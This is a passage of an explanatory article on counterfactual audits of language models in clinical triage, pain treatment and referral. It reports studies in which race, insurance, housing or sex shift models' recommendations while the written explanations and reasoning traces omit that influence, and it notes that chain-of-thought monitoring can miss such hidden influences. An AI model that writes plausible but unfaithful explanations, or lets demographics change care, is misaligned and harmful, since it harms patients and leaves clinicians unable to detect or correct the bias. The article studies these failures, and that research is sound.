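# How patient demographics change language models' clinical recommendations, and whether the models' explanations say so

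## Clinical recommendations, explanations and what counts as an omitted influence

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by continuing the text they receive. Developers train them on very large collections of writing, including medical writing, and then tune them to answer questions and follow instructions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reports that developers are embedding these models in tools for clinical documentation, triage and decision support. To test whether a model treats patients with the same symptoms alike, researchers give it the same written case several times and change only the patient's race, sex, income or insurance. This design is known as a label-swap experiment or counterfactual audit. If the recommendation changes, researchers can also check whether the model's written reasons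 mention the detail that changed it.

### How a model answers a patient case

The model receives the case as plain text that gives the patient's age, complaint, vital signs and examination findings, followed by an instruction such as "assign an acuity level". It breaks this text into tokens (words and pieces of words) and computes the probability of each possible next token. Software then picks one token and adds it to the text. These two steps, calculating probabilities and adding a token, repeat until the answer is complete.

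Most of the variation between runs arises because, under common settings, the software picks each token at random, with likelier tokens picked more often. A model that assigns 70% probability to one acuity level and 30% to another will give the second answer in about three runs out of ten for an identical patient. Researchers can switch the randomness off and always take the likeliest token, as Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) did in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*. Even then, some variation remains. Young and Matthews cite earlier work in which models gave different answers to identical prompts at settings that should have made them deterministic. The noise floor is the share of paired runs that differ when the prompt hasn't changed, and a demographic effect has to be distinguishable from it.

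At emergency triage, a nurse gives each arriving patient an acuity level, usually from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). On the Emergency Severity Index, which many American hospitals use, level 1 means that the patient needs an immediate life-saving intervention. Level 2 covers high-risk situations, an altered mental state and severe pain or distress. Levels 3 to 5 are for stable patients and depend on how many resources, such as blood tests or scans, the patient will probably need: two or more at level 3, one at level 4 and none at level 5. Aljohani and colleagues tested ten open-source models on children's emergency cases, comparing each model's answers to the same case with and without an added line about the patient. They count a less urgent level with the added line as undertriage and a more urgent one as overtriage. Undertriage can leave a seriously ill child waiting, while overtriage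 takes up staff and beds that another patient may need more.

In other experiments, the model recommends which further tests to order, or which pain medicine to give and at what dose. The pain question is often whether to give opioids, the class of strong painkillers that includes morphine. In a last group, the model recommends whether the patient should go home, to a doctor's appointment or to the emergency room, or be transferred to another hospital.

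An explanation is whatever reasons a model writes for its recommendation. An explanation written after the recommendation cannot have contributed to it, because the model has already given the recommendation and is adding text that fits. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is step-by-step text that the model writes before the recommendation. The trace can affect the recommendation because it becomes part of the input the model uses to compute it.

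A reasoning trace need not show how the model reached its answer. A model may lean towards an answer before the trace begins and then write steps that lead there, which researchers call rationalisation. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, argue that a trace can be incomplete even when the model could not have answered without it. They give the example of a model that needs its trace to convert laboratory values into familiar units, while the patient's age affects the answer through a single internal step that does not appear in the text. Explanations and reasoning traces are decision traces when somebody reads them as a record of how the decision was made.

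### Human disparities in pain care

Clinicians wrote much of the text from which models learn medicine, and their treatment of pain has differed by race and sex. *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016) cites an emergency-department study in which 57% of Black patients with a broken limb received pain medicine, against 74% of white patients who reported similar pain. *Racial Disparities in Opioid Prescribing in the United States* (Hirani, Benkli and colleagues) pooled studies of American adults and found that the odds of receiving an opioid were 17% lower for Black patients and 20% lower for Hispanic patients than for white patients, but found no significant difference in who received any painkiller. The racial gap has closed in at least one setting. *Equity in the Early Pain Management of Long Bone Fractures* (Jehle, Paul and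 colleagues, 2024) found that emergency departments gave opioids to 20.7% of white and 14.4% of Black patients with long bone fractures in 2003–2008, and to nearly equal shares in 2021–2023. Recent figures still show a difference by sex. *The gender pain gap in prehospital analgesia* (Schmidt, Busch and colleagues, 2026) found that 50.0% of women and 57.1% of men received an opioid in 106,888 German air-rescue missions, although both reported the same average pain. Women's odds were still about 10% lower after adjustment for age, trauma and the severity of the case. *Sex bias in pain management decisions* (Guzikevits, Gordon-Hecker and colleagues, 2024) also found that women were less likely to be prescribed pain relief in 21,851 emergency discharge notes, even after adjustment for pain scores. The prescription rates in that study were 38% for women and 47% for men in Israel, and 26% and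 31% in the United States (King's College London, *Study finds women less likely to be prescribed pain relief than men*, 2024).

Hoffman and colleagues looked for beliefs that might explain the racial gap. They asked 222 white medical students and residents to judge fifteen statements about biological differences between Black and white people, eleven of them false. The trainees also rated the pain of two mock patients, one Black and one white, and recommended medication for each. About half marked at least one false statement as possibly, probably or definitely true. A quarter of the 28 residents gave one of these answers to the claim that Black people have thicker skin. Trainees who accepted more of the false statements rated the Black patient's pain lower than the white patient's and made less accurate treatment recommendations. Those who accepted few of them tended to rate the Black patient's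 pain higher and showed no racial difference in treatment. Counting "possibly true" as a belief is a lenient standard, and the study shows only an association. Still, such claims circulate in writing, so a model could learn them without processing any patient records.

### When an attribute may change the answer

The effect of race or sex is hard to isolate in hospital records because real patients differ in many other ways. *Inequities in Opioid Administration by Race and Ethnicity for Hospitalized Patients* covers 13,058 hospital stays. Before adjustment, Black patients received more opioid per day than white patients (81.3 against 57.9 milligrams, in morphine equivalents). After adjustment, they received less (83.2 against 128.1). A label-swap experiment avoids this problem by comparing each case with a copy that differs in only one line.

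The experiment shows that the answer changed when the attribute changed. Counting answers can't settle whether it should have changed, which is a medical and moral question. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions and leaves whether the shift is fair to a separate check of the specific task.

Thyroid disorders are considerably more common in women than in men, so a doctor has a legitimate statistical reason to consider a patient's sex when test results are ambiguous. In their thyroid diagnosis experiments, Bürger and colleagues count the influence of sex where it makes the correct diagnosis more likely. A trace that omits this influence is incomplete, even though the influence isn't unfair to the patient.

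Race, by contrast, is not a clinical reason to change the dose of pain medicine for a broken leg. Some statements about racial differences in health are true. Hoffman and colleagues included four in their questionnaire, such as that white people are less susceptible to heart disease, but a difference in rates of heart disease has no bearing on how much a fracture hurts. If a model's opioid recommendation changes with race while the injury and the reported pain stay the same, it is hard to see a clinical justification.

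Whether insurance should influence triage is contested. In their prompt, Aljohani and colleagues list it with race, language and housing among the invalid grounds for an acuity level, and tell the model to ignore such details unless the case states that they change clinical urgency. That seems right for urgency, since an insurance card does not make an infection more or less dangerous. It is less clear whether insurance should affect where a patient is sent. *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) considers the objection that an uninsured patient may be unable to get a specialist's appointment, whereas an American emergency department must treat patients regardless of ability to pay. Sending that patient to the emergency room could then be the practical choice, and clinicians do consider access to care when they plan a discharge. Wong replies that a clinician who adjusts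 for access can say so and be corrected, but a patient can't contest an adjustment that the model doesn't disclose. Wong also notes that the symptoms in the test case call for urgent assessment whoever has them, so a lower referral rate for well-insured patients is undertriage and can't be justified by their better access to care.

So an effect of insurance on the acuity level counts against a model, but an effect on the destination might not, as long as the model gives insurance as a reason.

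### Citing, restating and omission

An explanation cites an attribute when it uses the attribute as a reason, as in "she has no insurance and may not get a follow-up appointment, so she should be seen tonight". It restates the attribute when it only repeats it from the case, as in "this 40-year-old uninsured woman has a severe headache". A keyword search does not separate the two. In Wong's experiment, 26% of the responses to patients with a stated social or economic detail contained words about access, cost or insurance, but on inspection almost all of these were incidental phrasing with no bearing on the recommendation. Arcuschin and colleagues also do not count repetition. They do count a dismissal, such as calling religion "not a factor", because it draws the reader's attention to religion and the reader can then ask about it.

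An influence counts as omitted when a demographic attribute measurably changes a model's answers but the explanations do not cite it. Both conditions are matters of degree, so researchers have to set thresholds. Arcuschin and colleagues require a statistically significant shift, then look only at the pairs of cases in which the decision flipped, and treat an influence as unmentioned if no more than 30% of those pairs cite it. In one of their examples, adding a sentence about a loan applicant's religion reversed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, although the applicant's finances were unchanged. Neither reasoning trace cited religion. Both discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, but one treated it as an insurmountable concern and the other as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness.

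Each of those traces is plausible, meaning that it would convince a reader, but an explanation is faithful only if it names what influenced the answer. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) show in *Walk the Talk?* that plausible explanations can be unfaithful. They asked GPT-3.5, an older model, to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and it preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. The explanations cited skills, personality and age, but never gender. One praised the younger candidate's problem-solving before the swap, and another praised the older candidate's experience after it. Matton and colleagues point out that an explanation that lists some reasons implies that anything it omits did not matter. Formal measures of faithfulness build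 on this by comparing an attribute's effect on the answers with how often explanations cite it.

### One case, two insurance statuses

An invented clinical case shows the difficulty. A 52-year-old man has had pain under his right ribs since a fatty meal the evening before, and has vomited once. His temperature is 37.9 °C, his pulse 96 and his blood pressure 132/80. His abdomen is tender on the right side but soft, and he rates the pain 6 out of 10. A researcher gives this text to a model twice, with one line changed.

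| | "Private insurance" | "No insurance" |
|---|---|---|
| Acuity level | 3 | 4 |
| Recommendation | Blood tests and an ultrasound scan now | Blood tests only, then a clinic appointment |
| Explanation | Pain under the right ribs with vomiting and a raised temperature suggests an inflamed gallbladder, which needs prompt imaging. | Stable blood pressure, a soft abdomen and pain after a fatty meal fit simple gallstone pain, which a clinic can follow up. |

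A nurse who sees only the right-hand answer has little reason to question it. Every finding in the explanation is true of this patient, and a reasonable colleague might reach the same conclusion. The explanation omits the temperature and the vomiting, but the other one omits the soft abdomen, and all short explanations leave some findings out. The nurse cannot tell from the text that the model would have selected different findings for a man with private insurance.

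Comparing the two answers shows that they are inconsistent, but not that insurance caused the difference, because the model might give either answer to either man on different runs. Suppose the researcher runs each version 100 times, and level 4 comes up 20 times with private insurance and 45 times without, while no explanation in either batch cites insurance. Insurance would then have a measurable effect that the explanations omit. The researcher still couldn't tell whether it influenced the answer for any particular uninsured man at level 4, because around 20 of those 45 answers would probably have come up anyway. Bürger and colleagues accept the same limit on their own experiments. Changing an attribute and resampling gives a minimum for how often it influenced a set of answers, but cannot show whether it influenced a given one.

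Wong's experiment is a real counterpart, but with the effect in the opposite direction. The patient reports two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes, which could mean raised pressure inside the skull. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the emergency room in 63% of runs when the patient was privately insured and 100% when the patient was uninsured. In the documented human pattern, poorer patients mostly get less care, so the model was not simply copying it. Wong tested one set of symptoms, with 30 runs per condition, and did not test these particular gaps for significance. A difference of 11 runs in 30 is still hard to attribute to chance, but GPT-5.4-mini's gap of 4 runs could be chance.

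The written reasons stayed clinical and nearly identical across conditions. The severity scores from Gemini 3.5 Flash, the third model in the experiment, also barely changed, averaging between 7.8 and 8.0 out of 10 in every condition. But its emergency referral rate rose from 23% for a patient in one of the city's "nicer postcodes" to 73% for one in public housing.

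## Experiments that change only the patient's stated demographics

A gap found in a single case, like the one in Wong's experiment, may not appear in others, so other researchers run the same comparison on hundreds of cases with dozens of demographic labels and measure an average effect.

Researchers collect or generate cases, and doctors check that each one is medically plausible and contains no demographic details. A script then copies every case several times. One copy, the control, mentions only "the patient". Each of the others adds a label such as "Black", "high-income", "transgender woman" or "unhoused" (homeless). The script sends every copy to every model with the same multiple-choice questions and converts the chosen answers into numbers. Since every label is added to every case, all the groups have the same illnesses, and a difference between their averages must come from the label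 or from chance.

Researchers report that difference in percentage points or as an odds ratio. The odds of a recommendation are the probability that the model makes it divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 50% chance gives odds of 1 and a 75% chance gives odds of 3. The odds ratio is the odds for a labelled patient divided by the odds for the control. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio above 1 means the model recommends the option more often for the labelled patient.

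### Early tests

Researchers tested GPT-2 and GPT-3, which preceded ChatGPT, by swapping the patient's race and sex in Q-Pain (2021), a set of 55 written pain cases. *AI chatbots not yet ready for clinical use* describes only one chest-pain scenario, in which ChatGPT offered a Black patient weaker pain relief than a white one. CLIMB (2024), a set of standard tests for clinical bias, used similar swaps to test diagnosis.

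In the most influential early work on GPT-4, Zack and colleagues (2024) asked it to invent patients with a given disease, and it overstated how closely some diseases follow race or sex. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4's lists of possible diagnoses showed no persistent bias against any one group and that its referrals did not differ significantly by race. Later models did worse at inventing patients, with a median misrepresentation of 44% for o3-mini and 31% for DeepSeek-R1, against 15% for GPT-4, according to Scimex's *New AI models still reproduce racial and gender stereotypes in medicine*. But this test only measures which patients a model invents, and a model that invents unrepresentative patients could still treat real ones alike.

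### Nine models and 1,000 emergency cases

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published a much larger experiment in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions: one unlabelled control and 31 that varied the patient's race, income, housing, gender identity and sexual orientation. Half of the cases were real and half synthetic, according to AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI*. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that the models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations.

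The models more often directed patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and often limited low- and middle-income patients to basic tests or none. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) adds that these main differences remained statistically significant after correction for the large number of comparisons.

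The group had posted a smaller version of the experiment in October 2024, with 500 synthetic cases, 23 identities and 432,000 answers. This version gives the size of the effect in individual models. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, asked four questions about each case:

- Is the patient urgent or non-urgent?
- Does the patient need no further tests, blood tests and a heart tracing, basic imaging such as an X-ray, or advanced imaging such as a CT scan?
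- Should the patient go home, stay for observation, or enter a ward or intensive care?
- Does the patient need a mental health assessment?

Only two of the nine models showed significant differences in urgency scores, and the differences were small. Llama-3.1-70B scored Black and Native American patients 2.7% higher than the control, and Gemma-2-9B scored unhoused patients 3.0% higher. Four models' testing recommendations varied, and the largest reported increase was 7.4%, for high-income patients in Qwen-2-72B. Seven models' recommendations on where to treat the patient varied. Phi-3.5-mini scored unhoused patients 13.6% higher on this measure, meaning it recommended more observation and admission.

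All nine models' mental health recommendations varied with the patient's demographics, and by much more. GPT-4o recommended a mental health assessment 73.3% more often for unhoused patients and 40.6% more often for transgender men. A few labels made recommendations less frequent. Phi-3.5-mini recommended an assessment 8.2% less often for Arab patients and 7.9% less often for Asian patients.

The small effects on urgency could be due to chance. Nine models, 23 labels and four questions make 828 comparisons, and about 41 of them would look significant at the 5% threshold even if no label had any effect. The increase in urgency for Black and Native American patients in Llama-3.1-70B has a p-value of 0.035, which chance could easily produce among that many comparisons. The mental health results are far stronger (p < 0.001) and appear in every model, so chance can't explain them.

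One likely reason mental health stands out is that the case contains less evidence about it than about the other questions. A fast pulse and low blood pressure make a patient urgent whoever the patient is. But a case about abdominal pain may contain nothing about the patient's state of mind, so the demographic label is the only information that seems relevant to mental health.

### The physician baseline

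The *Nature Medicine* experiment compared the model's answer to each labelled case with its answer to the unlabelled case and with a baseline derived from physicians' judgments. The first comparison measures how much the label changed the model's answer, but not whether the model's usual answer was appropriate. A model that recommends a scan for everybody treats all groups alike but still recommends far too many scans. The physician baseline provides a standard for how often a recommendation is medically warranted.

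The experiment's best-known figure relies on that baseline. Healthcare Innovation reports that models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times more often than was clinically indicated. This figure combines the effect of the demographic label with any general tendency of the models to recommend too many assessments. Suppose physicians would assess 10% of a set of patients, while a model recommends assessment for 30% of them without a label and 65% with one. The model's rate with the label is then 6.5 times the physicians' rate but only about twice its rate without the label.

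Some LGBTQIA+ groups have higher rates of depression, which could justify assessing them somewhat more often. But it is hard to see how that could justify an increase this large for emergency patients who came in about something else, and the researchers concluded that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences.

The group also tried to reduce the differences by changing the prompts. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that this reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases.

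### The retest of GPT-5

In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) put the same four questions to OpenAI's GPT-5, using 500 emergency cases with 32 labels and a control. They found no improvement over GPT-4o, and several measures seemed worse. GPT-5 rated cases from several marginalised groups as more urgent but recommended less advanced testing for them. It recommended mental health screening in 100% of cases for several LGBTQIA+ labels, compared with GPT-4o's 41% to 73% for comparable groups.

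GPT-5 was the least biased model in *FairMedQA* (2025), a benchmark that changes patient demographics in medical exam questions. Its accuracy differed by 3 percentage points between demographic groups, compared with more than 19 points for the most biased model. GPT-5-Mini's diagnostic accuracy was 13 points higher than GPT-4.1-Mini's, and its accuracy gap between groups was 8 points smaller.

These results can both be right because the tasks differ. An exam question has one correct answer, and a model with more medical knowledge is more likely to give it regardless of the patient's stated demographics. There is no single correct answer to whether a mental health assessment is indicated when the case doesn't mention the patient's mood, so greater medical knowledge does less to keep the recommendation from changing with the demographics. A good score on exam questions is therefore weak evidence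 that a model will treat patients alike when the task requires judgment.

### Opioids

Documented disparities in pain care by human clinicians mostly involve Black patients receiving less treatment. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether models behave similarly in *LLM-Guided Pain Management*. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate 1,000 cases of acute pain, half of them in patients with cancer, and two physicians checked every batch. Ten models answered ten questions about each of the 34 versions of every case, which gave 3.4 million answers. The models scored the patient's pain, rated the risk of addiction and drug-seeking, and chose a treatment from eight categories that ranged from no medication to high-dose opioids.

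The models gave almost identical pain scores to every group, unlike the trainees with false beliefs about race in Hoffman and colleagues' study. The models' later judgments about risk and treatment did differ between groups.

| Cases without cancer | Unlabelled | Unhoused | Low-income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid recommended | 38.0% | 41.0% | 36.2% |
| Odds ratio for an opioid | 1 | 1.64 | 0.78 |
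| Change in risk score (10-point scale) | – | +1.45 | +0.51 |
| Odds ratio for "stress affects the pain" | 1 | 7.45 | 2.51 |

The risk score combines addiction risk, drug-seeking and expected failure to follow instructions. The models rated both unhoused and low-income patients as riskier than the control, but recommended more opioids for the unhoused patients and fewer for the low-income ones, so higher risk ratings did not consistently go with either more or fewer opioids. Omar and colleagues suggest that the models associate "unhoused" with a history of opioid use and treat "low-income" as a reason to withhold opioids, but the experiment did not test this.

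The effect looks larger in the odds ratios than in the percentages. A rise from 38% to 41% corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.13, but the reported figure is 1.64, probably because the statistical model accounts for differences between cases. If most cases clearly do or don't need an opioid, a demographic label can change the answer only in the borderline ones. It may have a considerable effect on those while barely changing the overall percentage.

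Among patients with cancer, the models recommended opioids for 79.5% of controls and about 85% of Black unhoused patients, the highest rate for any group. The abstract mentions rates above 90%, which must refer to particular models or subsets, since no group's average across all ten models was that high. Most of the gaps in opioid recommendations were smaller in relative terms than among patients without cancer. The gap in anxiety treatment was wider, with rates of 47% for Black unhoused patients and 39% for controls.

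The paper's figures suggest that housing affects opioid recommendations much more than race does, although the paper concludes that models consistently recommend more opioids to Black patients. Among patients without cancer, the odds ratio for an opioid recommendation was 1.73 for Black unhoused patients and 1.61 for white unhoused patients. It was 1.31 for Black gay or lesbian patients and 1.21 for white gay or lesbian patients. Changing race from white to Black therefore raised the odds by only 7% in the first pair and 8% in the second.

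### An experiment that found no difference

Six months earlier, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, had reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Racial, ethnic, and sex bias in large language model opioid recommendations* (Young, Enichen and colleagues, 2024). They took 40 real cases of abdominal pain, back pain, headache, and muscle or joint pain from a database of hospital notes. They replaced the original race and sex in each case with every combination of six racial groups and two sexes, which made 480 versions. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini rated each patient's pain and recommended treatment.

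Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences* reports that neither GPT-4's nor Gemini's opioid recommendations differed by patients' race or sex. Gemini was more likely than GPT-4 to recommend opioids, even though Gemini most often rated the pain as moderate and GPT-4 most often rated it as severe.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain their seemingly contradictory results. Young and colleagues did not vary housing, income or sexual orientation, the labels with the clearest effects in the later study. They also had far fewer answers, 80 per racial group from each model. If about 40% of patients in each group receive an opioid recommendation, a gap of up to 15 percentage points between two groups could easily be chance, though matching the cases narrows this somewhat. In their opioid study, Omar and colleagues collected 5,000 answers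 per label for each type of pain (500 cases across ten models), enough to detect a gap of about 2 points.

A 7% or 8% rise in the odds would move a 40% rate by less than 2 points, so Young and colleagues could not have detected it. Their result is good evidence against a large effect of race or sex in those two models, but it is not evidence about the effect of housing. Their cases have the advantage of coming from notes that clinicians wrote about real patients, whereas a language model wrote the cases in the larger study.

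### Insurance and transfers to other hospitals

Most of the large experiments leave out insurance. Liu and colleagues included it in a test of three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan. They wrote versions of 19 published teaching cases with all 32 combinations of sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance. Each model answered every version 25 times, for a total of 45,600 answers. Testing every combination lets researchers estimate the average effect of insurance across patients of different sex, ethnicity, education and income.

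The models recommended transfer to another health facility 4.5 percentage points more often for uninsured patients than for insured ones. This was significant in 16 of the 19 cases, but Qwen accounted for most of the difference. The models also recommended transfer 1.1 points more often for minority patients and 0.8 points more often for low-income patients. Recommendations for advanced imaging did not vary significantly with any of the five attributes, unlike in the *Nature Medicine* experiment.

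Liu and colleagues interpret the transfers as possible refusals to treat, and link them to the financial risk that an uninsured patient poses to a Chinese hospital. That is plausible, but the number alone can't establish it, because a transfer can also send a patient to better or cheaper care. In Wong's experiment, the uninsured patient's extra referrals were to an emergency room, where a doctor would see the patient sooner. Whether a higher referral rate helps or harms the patient therefore depends on where the patient is now and where the model proposes to send them.

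In the same study, models rated their agreement with statements about pain treatment on a five-point scale. They agreed slightly more when the patient was a man (4.25 against 4.12 in one case and 3.24 against 3.07 in another). These gaps are statistically significant, but nobody knows whether differences this small would change a prescription. The study is often cited as evidence that Chinese models recommend less pain medicine for women, but that evidence is limited.

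Education made a larger difference. In a clinic case where the correct diagnosis was a panic attack, Qwen listed panic attack among its top three diagnoses in 98.3% of answers for patients with only primary schooling and 30.8% for university graduates. The less educated patients received better answers in this case, but the same tendency would harm a less educated patient whose heart problem looked like anxiety.

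### Insurance and urgency in children's triage

Aljohani and colleagues used 352 real emergency visits to test whether insurance affects the acuity levels that models assign to children. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) had already tested combinations of race and sex in triage, but Aljohani and colleagues covered many more attributes, including interpreter needs, housing and how the child arrived. The table gives the share of cases in which an added line changed the answer from one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B.

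| Line added to the case | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial insurance | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| No insurance | 14.5% | 5.1% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homelessness | 2.6% | 15.6% |
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.1% |
| White | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 10.5% | 8.5% |

The model gave uninsured children somewhat more urgent levels than insured children, the same direction as in Wong's experiment. Stating that a child was uninsured lowered the urgency level in 14.5% of cases compared with giving no label, but stating that the child was insured lowered it even more often. Much of the change seems to come from adding a line at all, or from the model treating a line that reports nothing alarming as reassurance. Even "White" and "Speaks English" changed the answer in 16% and 19% of cases. To estimate the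 effect of insurance, researchers therefore have to compare the two insurance lines with each other, not with the unlabeled case.

The difference between Black and white children is small in this model, while housing and language have much larger effects. Both would lead to the disadvantaged child being seen sooner. In a crowded department, this could still cause harm if it put that child ahead of a sicker one.

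Neither size nor medical training made the models reliably steadier. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the largest, changed its answer in 53% of the demographic tests, giving a more urgent answer in 32% and a less urgent one in 21%. Most of this would not show up in an average, because increases and decreases in urgency cancel out. MedGemma-27B-Text-IT, Google's medical model, changed its answer in 72% of the tests. The steadiest model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B that Aljohani and colleagues had trained further on triage cases, which changed its answer in fewer than 5% of the tests.

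A model could achieve a low figure by ignoring anything added to the case. To rule this out, the researchers added clinical facts that should change the answer. When they added that the child was having a seizure on arrival, the retrained model raised the urgency in every case, so it had apparently learned to give the seizure more weight than the child's insurance.

### Specialist referral

Changing a patient's demographics does not always change a model's recommendations. In *AI-assisted rheumatology triage changes with referral framing*, Omar, Naffaa and colleagues (2026) tested five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on referrals to rheumatology, the specialty that treats arthritis and related diseases. Doctors wrote 30 cases, and the researchers rephrased each one three times and ran every version five times. Across more than 200,000 queries, race, socioeconomic status and language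 barriers had no detectable effect, although the researchers had expected demographic details to cause the greatest distortion.

The wording of the case did affect the models' answers. When the case described the patient as anxious, the models attributed the symptoms to psychological causes in 13.1% of answers, compared with 4.5% at baseline. A dismissive remark from the referring doctor also led the models to treat the case as less urgent.

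This null result is more convincing because the group had repeatedly found demographic effects with similar methods, and because the same experiment did detect an effect of wording. The models, specialty and questions all differed from those in the emergency experiments, so the result doesn't show that newer models are free of bias. It does raise the possibility that demographics affect care indirectly, through wording. If clinicians more often describe women as anxious, for example, a model that responds to "anxious" would treat women differently even if it didn't respond to their sex. Changing only the demographic label can't detect this, because the rest of the text stays the same.

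### More care, less care and care of the wrong kind

The same label can have opposite effects on the same type of recommendation. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 100 cases of digestive complaints. Compared with the control, the odds of a mental health recommendation were 63% higher for Black unhoused patients, 50% higher for Black transgender women and 49% higher for low-income patients.

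*Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 100 emergency cases of dizziness and found the reverse. Mental health referrals fell by 12.2 percentage points for Black transgender women, by 9.1 points for Black homeless patients and by 7.7 points for homeless patients whose race was not stated. Recommendations for brain imaging rose by 4.0 points for low-income patients, whereas low-income patients in the *Nature Medicine* experiment had received less imaging. The dizziness experiment ran each combination ten times, for just over two million answers, and its confidence intervals are narrow, so the fall in mental health referrals is unlikely to be due to chance.

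Nobody has explained the reversal. The experiments used different models and different complaints. With dizziness, a model might take homelessness as a sign of injury, drug use or untreated illness, and so look for a physical cause. In a patient with long-standing stomach trouble, it might take homelessness as a sign of stress. The experiments don't test this explanation, but it fits another of their results, that the gaps in the dizziness cases shrank when the case contained clearer diagnostic information. A label seems to matter most when the symptoms have several possible explanations.

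These findings suggest that the models are not simply copying human neglect. Omar and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the models perpetuate existing disparities, which fairly describes recommending fewer scans for poorer patients. It does not fit their finding that the models were slightly more likely to rate Black patients as urgent, or the extra opioids that the models recommended for unhoused patients. A model may have learned from texts that warn about undertreatment as well as from records of it, and developers also train models to avoid discrimination. Either could lead a model to recommend more care for some groups than for otherwise identical patients, but no one has established what causes these effects.

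Unneeded care can harm patients. A CT scan exposes them to radiation, an opioid carries a risk of addiction, and a mental health assessment can delay the search for a physical cause. An audit that checks only for undertreatment would miss these harms.

### Real patients and random variation

In a label-swap experiment, the model reads a tidy case with one conspicuous label and picks an answer from a list. Real patient records are longer and messier, and a clinician may reject the model's advice. The effect could be smaller in practice, because a label is easier to overlook in a long record, or larger, because real cases are often ambiguous. Aljohani and colleagues found some evidence that it could be larger. GPT-OSS-120B changed its answer in 53% of demographic tests on real children's visits but in only 26% on cases in the style of a triage handbook. Most of the other experiments rely wholly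 or partly on synthetic cases. The results might not apply to newer models either, since the models tested in September 2024 are several generations old.

Mentioning a demographic detail at all may also affect the recommendation. Doctors don't usually mention a patient's sexual orientation in a note about a sprained wrist, so a model may treat its inclusion as a sign that the writer thought it was relevant. A control that mentions only "the patient" doesn't test for this, but researchers can add an equally irrelevant detail to it.

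Random variation is harder to rule out than the size of these experiments suggests. The opioid study's 3.4 million answers equal 1,000 cases times 34 versions, ten models and ten questions, so each model answered each question about each version of each case only once. The 2024 emergency experiment and the gastroenterology experiment also collected one answer per combination. The emergency and opioid experiments used the models' default settings, under which answers usually vary from run to run.

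One answer per combination is enough to estimate an average, because random changes in opposite directions tend to cancel out over hundreds of cases, while a steady gap between two labels still shows up. But it can't show how many individual patients the label affected. Suppose a model calls a patient urgent 70% of the time and non-urgent 30% of the time, with or without a label. Two runs will then disagree 42% of the time, so a researcher who counts disagreements will find a high flip rate even though the label has no effect.

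Scores that ignore direction have the same problem, because chance alone makes them greater than zero. For their overall bias score, Omar and colleagues took the absolute difference between each group's average and the control's, so a rise and a fall both counted as positive.

Before testing any demographic labels, Aljohani and colleagues ran each of ten models five times on the same cases with randomness switched off. Seven models gave identical answers every time, but one small medical model gave the same answer all five times in only 3.7% of cases. They left it out of the bias analysis, where its inconsistency would have looked like extreme sensitivity to every label. This check can't show how a model behaves at the settings that hospitals and patients actually use. To find that out, researchers have to run the unchanged case many times at those settings and compare the effect of adding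 labels with the variation between those runs, as Young and Matthews did for pain treatment in 2026.

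## Experiments that also measure the model's own inconsistency

A model's answer may change by chance, so researchers who also rerun the unchanged case compare three figures. The flip rate is the share of paired cases in which the answer differs after a change to the patient description. The noise floor is the share in which the answer differs when the same case is rerun unchanged. The directional difference is the net gap between two groups after flips in opposite directions cancel out.

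Suppose a model reads 1,000 emergency cases, each once with a male patient and once with a female one, and rates the patient as urgent or not. In 600 clear cases, its rating never varies. The other 400 are borderline, and the model is equally likely to give either rating, whatever the patient's sex. Two such ratings disagree half the time, so about 200 of the 1,000 pairs flip, a flip rate of 20%. The woman gets the urgent rating in about 100 of those pairs and the man in the other 100, so the directional difference is about zero. The noise floor is also 20%, since sending the male version twice would produce as many disagreements.

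A second model could produce the same flip rate and the same directional difference for a different reason. This model always gives the same answer to the same text, but it rates women as less urgent than men in 100 cases of chest pain and as more urgent in 100 cases of abdominal pain. Its noise floor is zero, and the patient's sex caused every flip.

### How often answers change when the prompt does not

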